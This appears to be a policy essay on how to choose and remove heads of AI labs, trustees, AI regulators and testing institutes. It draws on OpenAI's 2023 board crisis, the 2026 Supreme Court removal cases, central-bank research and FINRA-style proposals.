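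Removal for cause means dismissal only for stated faults. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Removal at will means dismissal for any reason or none. A fixed term gives little protection unless removal requires cause, because a selector who can dismiss at will can end the term at any time.

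### OpenAI in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he waited until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

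The three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive the same day. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company.

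Fortune (2025) recounts that the staff revolted and Altman had a brief stint at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* adds that Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the company's mission.

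That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it and that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner has publicly disputed this and denied setting up the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Both accounts suggest the directors had no settled plan for who would run the company.

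Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned, according to Newsday, while D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

### What the review and the testimony added

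In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns.

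Both sides could claim support from this. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes what the person says, even if nothing the person did requires dismissal. But directors who had already taken Altman back chose the investigators and wrote the summary, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

The later testimony makes the directors' concerns look more sincere but their preparation look worse. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he hadn't spoken to several people named in the memo because it "didn't occur" to him. He now thinks secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

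More evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Murati testified that Altman had been deceptive at times. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Toner said no single event had led to the dismissal. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

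Many of these people had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk owns a competitor, Altman was defending his reputation, and some of the critics had fallen out with him. Sutskever is a slightly better witness than most because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and could have lost money by damaging it. It seems that several senior colleagues really had stopped trusting Altman. It is much harder to say whether that justified dismissing him, partly because nobody heard his side at the time.

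### Making a dismissal hold

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. That depended on whether the company could keep working without him.

A small change in support can decide how many employees follow a dismissed chief executive, because some will leave only if enough of their colleagues do. Suppose 30% of the staff would leave regardless of what others did, another 40% would leave if at least a quarter of their colleagues did, and the remaining 30% would leave if at least half did. The first group's departure would prompt the second group to leave, and then the third, so the company would lose everyone. If a better explanation from the board cut the first group to 20%, nobody else would follow, and the company would keep 80% of its staff.

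| What the board needed | What it had in November 2023 | What it could have done first |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others would accept | A memo based largely on one executive's material | Ask outside lawyers to interview the people named |
| A fair process | No hearing for Altman | Suspend him for a short time and hear his reply |
| Support from staff and investors | No advance notice to them | Prepare a fuller explanation for the first day |
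| A successor who could last | An interim chief executive who lasted days | Agree terms with a longer-term candidate |

Each of these steps would have raised the risk of a leak, and Sutskever had some reason to fear that Altman would outmanoeuvre the directors. A suspension might have been the best compromise, since it would have kept Altman from running the company during the inquiry without asking everyone to accept a final decision at once. He could still have rallied his supporters, but the board's position would have been easier to defend.

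The staff's power was partly a safeguard, because they might have been correcting a bad decision. But if a board can remove only unpopular leaders, it offers little protection against a popular leader who takes too many risks.

### Political pressure on a board

Outside pressure can also bring a chief executive back, or at least appear to. Suppose an AI chip company dismisses its chief executive over a possible security risk, then reverses the decision two weeks later after officials tell the board there is no danger, and the president claims credit for the reversal.

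The claim would be weak evidence that the president had forced the board's decision, since politicians often claim credit for things they had little to do with. The board would also have good reason to consult officials, who might know more about the risk. But the government decides which advanced chips a company may export, so officials could put a good deal of pressure on the directors without explicitly threatening them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such pressure from sincere security advice.

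A lab's board could face the same problem if it dismissed a chief executive the president liked, or kept one he disliked. It would help if the independent directors made the decision, recorded every contact with officials and published as much of that record as secrecy allowed.

### Trump v. Slaughter

A president has no legal power to choose or remove a private company's chief executive, but has considerable power over regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court.

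In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner, at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from such dismissal.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can't be responsible for officials he can't remove. On his reading, the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. He counted the FTC's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive. He also argued that making an agency independent of the president doesn't free it from politics, because it tends to give Congress more influence, and that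 voters who dislike what an agency does should know whom to blame.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two other justices joined, pointed out that the Constitution mentions no way of dismissing officials except impeachment. Congress and presidents had set up commissions with protected members since 1887 because, she argued, some decisions need expertise and fairness and shouldn't depend on who is in favour with the president. Congress gave these agencies large powers partly because no president fully controlled them, and the president now has those powers as well.

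Roberts's point about blame is serious, because an AI regulator who became too friendly with the labs and couldn't be dismissed would be a problem. But a president who wants good relations with AI companies may dismiss a regulator for being strict. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports Slaughter's complaint that presidents can now fire watchdogs and "replace them with lapdogs". Merit selection does little to prevent this if the president can dismiss whoever is selected.

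### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the court left Lisa Cook in her post as a governor of the Federal Reserve. The president had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. He was the first president in the bank's 111-year history to try to dismiss a governor. Her term runs until 2038.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook was entitled to notice of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that without this threshold, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted on interest rates. The Court didn't decide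 whether the allegation against Cook was true or whether it would justify dismissal.

Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC by its history, since the country's first national banks, in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control. Three of the four dissenters objected that the court had settled too much too early. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The fourth, Clarence Thomas, called the decision "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch" (quoted by the ABA Journal). Sotomayor, dissenting in the FTC case, asked why only monetary policy should get an exception. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the distinction between the Federal Reserve and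 the FTC has few firm supporters on the court.

### What the rulings mean for an AI regulator

An AI regulator could copy the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms but probably not its governors' protection from dismissal. The legal case for that protection relies on the Fed's similarity to the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and an AI regulator has no comparable predecessor. The table gives the likely position for several kinds of body.

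| Kind of AI body | Who could dismiss its head |
|---|---|
| A federal regulator that writes rules, issues fines or sues | The president, at will |
| A federal body that only investigates and reports to Congress | Unsettled; Congress may be able to require cause |
| A testing centre inside a department, like the one in the Commerce Department | Its department; the president's power to act directly is unsettled |
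| A state regulator | Whoever state law names, on the grounds it sets |

The second row comes from a passage where Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with purely "investigative and informative" work in aid of Congress. Congress might therefore be able to protect a testing institute's director from dismissal, even though it could not protect the regulator who acts on the institute's findings. This would be odd but useful, because a president who dismissed the regulator would still face an independent public report.

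Congress has other options, and *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes several of them. The Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement. Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority for decisions.

These rules could backfire in AI. Suppose a commission has five seats and needs four members to act. If the president dismisses two members, the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms a replacement. This restrains a president who wants the commission to work, but helps one who wants it to stop. While the commission cannot act, releases are blocked if labs need its approval first, but if it has to step in to stop a release, as OpenAI's safety committee does, every release goes ahead.

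### Does security of tenure improve results?

Central banks provide the longest record. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared 72 countries. Rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence predicted little about inflation. Turnover of governors was a much better predictor there, and countries that changed governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Argentina, an extreme case, changed its governor almost once a year on average.

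Many of those governors served for much less time than their legal terms. As at OpenAI, the written rules were a poor guide to who could really remove whom.

High turnover may be a result of high inflation rather than its cause, though, because a government may dismiss a governor when prices are rising fast. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) found evidence of this in data on more than 130 countries. *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?* (de Haan and Kooi, 2000) found that the link between turnover and inflation in developing countries disappeared when countries with very high inflation were left out. Low turnover isn't always a good sign, since a governor who does whatever the government wants may last for decades. The evidence suggests that frequent replacement is a warning sign, but not that longer terms alone would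 fix a weak institution.

The evidence of cause and effect is better for ordinary staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party barely lost an election with those where it barely won. When a new party took over, it replaced many more municipal staff, including school managers, and test scores in municipal schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. There was no effect on scores in local schools the mayor didn't control.

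The loss is small for each pupil, but it affected whole school systems after a single election. Disruption may have contributed, and so may worse appointees, since winning parties in Brazil often give jobs to their supporters. Both could happen at an AI testing centre. A new director who replaced the team would lose people who knew how last year's models had behaved and which tests had missed a problem.

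If an official needs a year to learn the job, they are fully informed for half of a two-year term, 75% of a four-year term and 88% of an eight-year term. The first few extra years therefore raise this share much more than later ones, while the harm from a bad appointee keeps growing with the length of the term. This favours terms of medium length, perhaps five to seven years, with a workable way to dismiss officials for serious faults.

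### Succession

A selector also needs to know who takes over if the office holder dies, falls ill or leaves suddenly. Even ten-day hospital stays by chief executives reduced profits at Danish companies. An AI lab must always have someone who can stop a dangerous release.

Organizations usually name a deputy who takes over automatically if the chief executive is removed. This prevents a gap, but a deputy picked by the chief executive may share the same faults or feel obliged to reinstate the chief executive. A deputy may also gain from the dismissal. At OpenAI, Murati supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo and then became interim chief executive. This gave doubters an easy reason to question the evidence, though it doesn't mean she acted from ambition. A board can avoid this problem by choosing in advance an emergency replacement who is unlikely to be a witness, such as an experienced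 outside director, to serve for a few months at most.

The succession plan should cover specific powers as well as the job title. If Altman left OpenAI suddenly, for example, staff would need to know whether anyone he had designated to approve releases could still do so, and who controlled access to the most capable models. A sensible emergency rule would bar anyone from approving a major release until the board has confirmed who is in charge.

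Controlling founders are harder to replace. A founder who is too ill to use their votes may still hold a majority, and a founder who dies may leave that majority to somebody no selector has assessed. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that Mark Zuckerberg could designate a successor to take control if he died while controlling the company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was Musk's opponent in court, so his testimony needs some caution, but control could be inherited wherever one person can pass on supervoting shares.

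Anthropic's arrangement does not depend on one person or one heir. The founders' share gives them control until fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance that fewer than three would remain after ten years would be about 10%. With a 10% chance of leaving each year, it would be about 54%. Founders who are friends might also leave together after a dispute, making a sudden loss of control more likely than in these estimates. Ordinary shareholders would then choose three directors, perhaps during a crisis, so it would matter a great deal whether the trustees had already filled all of their own seats.

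## Choosing a procedure for each post

Elected regulators kept electricity prices down, while appointed treasurers were better at refinancing city debt, and exams did more for American post offices than for customs houses. The best procedure therefore depends on the post. Four questions help to match one to the other:

- Can outsiders tell whether the holder is doing the job well? If they can, elections, renewable terms and the threat of dismissal will correct many poor choices. If they can't, the selector has to check candidates more carefully beforehand and make the holder publish more.
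- Who would gain from a bad appointment? These people may know useful things about the candidates, but they shouldn't make the choice.
- How fast must somebody correct a mistake? If the answer is days, the selector needs a quick way to suspend the holder, or somebody else needs the power to reverse the decision.
- How many people could do the job? With a large pool, strict conflict rules and drawing lots cost little. With a small one, it is better to spend money on search and pay, and to be sparing with extra hurdles.

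The table gives rough answers for four posts.

| Post | Can outsiders judge the work? | Who gains from a bad appointment? | How fast must mistakes be corrected? | Qualified pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a lab | Profits yes, safety mostly no | Investors in a hurry; managers who want a lenient boss | Days | Small, mostly insiders |
| Trustee or public-interest director | Rarely, except in a crisis | The managers they oversee | Months for a trustee, days for a director | Fairly large |
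| Head of a regulator that can block models | They see a block, but not a careless approval | Labs; politicians with friends or enemies at the labs | Weeks | Small |
| Head of a testing institute | Only if it publishes | Labs; a government that wants good news | Months | Small |

### Dividing the choice

Nearly everyone who might choose an AI regulator could gain from a bad one. Letting each of two selectors veto the other's choice may help, depending on why they veto candidates.

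Let *b* be the share of nominees who would do the job badly. Suppose each veto stops a bad nominee with probability *d* and a good one with probability *f*. After *n* independent vetoes, the odds that the person appointed is bad are

*b* / (1 − *b*) × [(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)]ⁿ

A veto therefore improves appointments only if *d* is greater than *f*. If the two are equal, it just uses up nominees. The table assumes that a fifth of nominees are bad and that each nomination takes four months, whether it succeeds or fails. A careful veto stops 60% of bad nominees and 10% of good ones.

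| Vetoes | Bad appointments | Average months to fill the post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 |
| One careful veto | 10% | 5 |
| Two careful vetoes, made independently | 5% | 6 |
| Two careful vetoes based on the same information | 10% | 5 |
| Two partisan vetoes, each stopping half of all nominees | 20% | 16 |
| One careful veto and one by a friend of the labs, who stops 10% of bad nominees and 60% of good ones | 20% | 11 |

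Two partisan vetoes leave the post empty for an extra year without improving the result. If one veto holder is careful and the other is a friend of the labs, the second veto exactly cancels the benefit of the first and adds six months to the search.

The second careful veto looks worthwhile. Over a five-year term, it prevents an average of about three months under a bad official and adds about one month of vacancy. It would be a mistake only if an empty office did more than three and a half times as much harm per month as a bad official. That could be true of a body that must act to stop a release, because every release goes ahead while the post is empty. The prospect of a veto may also deter selectors from proposing bad candidates, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

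The US Senate may soon become a more independent check on the president, since Democrats will control it from January, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. But a Senate run by the other party is also more likely to reject nominees for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Two rules reduce the risk of vacancies. One is a deadline with a default. In Missouri, for example, the commission chooses the judge if the governor doesn't do so in time. The other lets each side strike names from a list instead of rejecting nominees one at a time. If a commission proposes five people and two bodies may each strike one, at least three remain, so disagreement can't leave the post empty.

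### Four procedures

The table gives a complete procedure for each post. The evidence for the steps varies a good deal in quality, and nobody has tested any of the four procedures as a whole.

| Step | Chief executive | Trustee | Head of a regulator | Head of a testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | A committee of directors who don't owe their seats to management | The sitting trustees list three people after an open search; a scientific academy fills two vacancies in five by itself | An independent commission publishes three names | A selection panel runs an open competition |
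| Who checks | An outside firm searches records and questions former subordinates; the safety committee sets an exercise | An outside firm; the candidate agrees to sell all AI shares | Background investigators, ethics officials and a Senate committee | The panel, using a practical task, a structured interview and references; the candidate agrees to sell all AI shares |
| Who decides | The full board, including most of its public-interest directors | A public draw from the three names | The president, with the Senate's consent | The head of the department, from the names the panel has passed |
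| Term | Five years, after which the board must vote to renew | Six years, once only | Six years, once only | Five years, renewable once by the panel |
| Removal | By the board at any time, normally after a short suspension and a hearing | For cause, by a public authority | For cause where the law allows; otherwise with published reasons | For cause, after a hearing |

#### Chief executive of a lab

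Directors who joined under the outgoing chief executive shouldn't run the search. Boards with many such directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, and they may be just as reluctant to choose a successor who would change things. But boards with an inside director hired people with stronger records as managers, so the search committee should question the lab's executives at length without giving them a vote.

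In the exercise, candidates could work through an old release decision using only the evidence available at the time. Work samples predict job performance fairly well but aren't a good test of honesty, so the interviews with former subordinates matter most for judging honesty.

The renewal vote responds to Taylor's estimate that directors behave as though replacing a chief executive were far more expensive than it is. A board that must vote to keep someone can't avoid the decision by doing nothing. The benefit of such a vote is only an inference from Taylor's model, and a friendly board could still renew the contract without much thought. The suspension and hearing respond to OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

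The most likely failure is a board that keeps a chief executive it should dismiss. Outsiders can get an early warning from company filings, which show when each director joined. If a public-interest director leaves and the seat stays empty or goes to someone who has worked for the chief executive, the board is becoming less able to act.

None of this applies while a founder can outvote everyone else. The best substitute is a body that can stop a release without having to remove the founder. OpenAI's safety committee has that power, although OpenAI has no controlling founder.

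#### Trustee or public-interest director

More people could serve on a board of trustees than in any of the other posts, because only two or three trustees need to be able to read a technical report critically. The rest can come from different fields, as long as they are good judges of people and evidence. With so many suitable candidates, it is practical to fill each seat by drawing lots among the best three. This gives up a little competence but cuts a company's chance of installing a friend by two-thirds. The case for the draw rests mostly on arithmetic, along with Venice's long use of lots to guard against bribery. For a technical seat, all three candidates should be technical people.

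The academy's appointments guard against slow drift. Suppose, as in the earlier model of drift, that the company gets a friend into one in five of the vacancies that the trustees fill, and that the trustees otherwise choose someone who resembles a randomly picked trustee. If the academy fills two in five of all vacancies with independent people, the expected share of independent trustees settles at 77%. Adding the draw, which cuts the company's chance from one in five to one in fifteen, raises that share to 91%. The Carlsberg Foundation already gets its directors from an academy.

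Trustees who serve a single six-year term don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. Anthropic's trustees serve one year at a time. Former trustees should wait two years before working for the company. A public authority would have the power to remove trustees, as in Denmark. In the United States, an attorney general could do this.

The trustees should choose public-interest directors and be able to replace them at any time, without a vote of the employees. The board may have only days to decide whether to suspend a chief executive or stop a release, so removing a director who won't act can't require a long procedure.

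The most likely failure is that trustees gradually come to see themselves as advisers to the company. The earliest sign may be the announcement of a new trustee. If the announcement is mostly about how the person will help the company and doesn't mention overseeing it, the selectors were probably looking for an adviser. A seat left empty past the deadline for filling it is a later and clearer sign.

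#### Head of a regulator with power to block a model

An election would tend to reward a lenient regulator, because voters rarely notice weak tests. A politician choosing alone may also choose badly. Winning parties in Brazil gave public jobs to less competent supporters, and US federal programmes run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career managers. Evidence from the courts suggests that a commission should do better, because judges chosen by commissions write more widely cited opinions.

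The president still chooses from the list because some political agreement is useful. Contracts overseen by officials who disagreed politically with the president ran further over budget. A list of three names gives the president room to find someone sympathetic without appointing an unqualified friend.

In the United States, the list would probably have to be advisory, and a Missouri-style default would probably be unlawful, because the Constitution lets the president nominate senior officials and the Senate confirm them. Publishing the names would at least make it embarrassing to ignore them. Congress could also require experience with AI and name a career deputy to take over whenever the post is empty.

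The six-year term gives the regulator time to learn the job, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can end it early, so much of the regulator's protection must come from other rules. If the regulator has to publish reasons for each approval and each block, a president who dismisses a regulator for being strict can't easily hide what they disagreed about. Labs should also be able to challenge a block in court within weeks, so that a bad decision can be corrected without dismissing the regulator.

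The most likely failure is a regulator chosen to please some labs or punish another. The first sign would come before the regulator makes any decision about a model, when the president nominates someone who wasn't on the list and doesn't explain why.

#### Head of a technical testing institute

The person in this post has the least need to agree with the president politically, because a test should give the same result whoever is president. Britain's rule that ministers can't appoint someone the panel has rejected fits this post well. The panel should include people who have tested models and some from other dangerous industries. For the practical task, candidates could look for the flaws in a test report.

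The pool of candidates is small, so former lab employees should be eligible if they sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a recent employer. Pay doesn't need to match what the labs offer, since a moderate raise was enough to attract more capable applicants in the Mexican programme.

If the institute only investigates and reports, Congress may be able to protect its director from dismissal at will, though the courts haven't settled this. The panel should decide whether the director gets a second term, since a director who depends on a minister for renewal has a reason to hold back awkward findings.

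The likely failure is that the institute stops reporting publicly. It may keep testing while officials decide what the public hears. A fixed publication date exposes this early, because anyone can see that a report is late. At the US centre, public reports paused the month before the director resigned.

### The FINRA model

The main proposals of 2026 cover what overseers should be able to do in much more detail than who should choose them. In July, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for a standards body that would test frontier models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Fortune (2026) reported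 that the SEC would also supervise the AI body, and that it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to organisations of this kind.

Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the public governors, who can't have significant business ties to brokers, and the few remaining industry governors. Terms last three years, and a governor can serve two in a row. Public governors must outnumber industry governors, so the board chooses most of its own members.

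FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board concluded that its examiners had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. FINRA also runs the public register that Egan and colleagues used to study misconduct by financial advisers. The register is an achievement, but firms still hired some of the offenders. It is hard to tell how much the make-up of FINRA's board contributed to either result, because American brokers have no second regulator of the same kind to compare it with.

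*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank) points to continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift. A bare majority of independent members gives little protection against this. Suppose a board has six independent members and five from industry, the industry members always vote together, and each independent member has a 10% chance of siding with them. Industry needs only one more vote to win, and if the independent members decide separately, it has about a 47% chance of getting one.

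| Independent members | Industry members | Chance that the industry gets a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 47% |
| 7 | 4 | 15% |
| 8 | 3 | 4% |

Two more independent seats therefore matter a great deal, at least if the members don't all drift for the same reason.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority-independent board that included experts such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Industry, government and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, would also have seats. He doesn't say who would appoint the members. If the board chose its own independent members, as FINRA does, whoever picked the first ones would have a lasting influence, like Anthropic's board when it picked the first trustees.

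The prize is also a doubtful guide because it is awarded for research, and success in one job may not carry over to another. The best salespeople, for example, tended to make worse managers than colleagues who had sold less. Several recent winners have also worked for large AI companies. A few famous scientists would be valuable on such a board, but most seats would be better filled by the trustee's procedure, in which an academy chooses some members and a draw selects others.

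A FINRA-style body might also have trouble blocking a model on its own. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. If the same reasoning applied to AI, SEC commissioners would have the final say, and the president can presumably now dismiss them at will.

Nguyen and colleagues would rely less on the board and separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. The labs could pay for shared testing equipment, and established public-interest institutions would run the tests. They suggest pairing an institution like RAND, which has experience of classified research, with a civil rights group. They also want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations.

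Their plan limits what a lab could gain from a bad appointment, because a lab that influenced the equipment budget still couldn't set the standard. They also want testing to become a career with its own conflict-of-interest rules, so that testers don't have to rely on the labs for their next job. But they don't say who would choose the institutions or fill the reserved seats. An allied government might send a diplomat when the body needed an engineer. A public-interest group whose board chooses its own successors can also drift from its purpose, so it would help to add a fixed-term contract and an open competition to renew it.

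### Who would choose the evaluators?

Other proposals rely on private evaluators for much of the checking, which makes choosing the evaluator as important as choosing the regulator. Anthropic's position on this has varied. A policy framework it published earlier in 2026 would have required each lab to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the lab. The Decoder reports that the framework also included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs couldn't choose a lenient one.

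The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

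The rule about fees doesn't remove this problem, because an evaluator paid the same fee for a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. Suppose five evaluators would catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of dangerous models. A lab that wants a lenient evaluation picks the last, so the check catches 50%. Assigning evaluators at random raises that to 70%. So does letting labs choose among evaluators who meet a minimum standard of 70%. Doing both raises it to 80%. The leaked draft had neither a minimum standard nor assignment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs saying that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, so assignment may return.

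Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. A federal judge is very well protected from both the labs and the president. But the judge would probably know little about AI, and might have to learn quickly. A court-appointed technical adviser, picked from a list that neither side controls, would help.

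A House discussion draft from June comes closer to a proper selection procedure. The director of the Commerce Department's testing centre would license and oversee auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Large labs would have to hire one every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* adds that auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but labs would still choose among the licensed auditors.

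The draft would also make the director's post far more valuable to the labs, because one lenient director could license many lenient auditors. The commerce secretary can currently fill that post without a hearing. A law that gives the director the power to license auditors should also set out how to choose the director, with at least the panel and practical task described above.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes the main passages on oversight in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under these principles, government agencies, "and/or third-party organizations they license", would test frontier models, and outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access. The government could block releases and even training, through a defined process meant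 to prevent arbitrary decisions. A "qualified agency" could also lengthen the waiting period before a lab used a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Licensing is a clear improvement on the leaked bill. The evaluators inside the labs are modelled on bank supervisors, but a bank doesn't pick its supervisor, and it is unclear from the quoted passages who would pick these evaluators. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily. Karpf (2026) objected to the same comparison in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank regulators are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. A legal power to block models would answer much of that objection, but it wouldn't stop a lab from inviting the evaluators it found easiest to work with. The agency should therefore assign evaluators and move them between labs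 every few years.

That leaves the head of the agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July Amodei's model for the agency was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The president nominates the FAA's administrator, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a five-year term. By law the administrator must have experience in aviation. A similar requirement for AI would rule out some of the worst patronage appointments, but not an experienced person who hoped to return to a lab. The law would therefore also need to require the head to sell any shares and observe a cooling-off period after leaving office.
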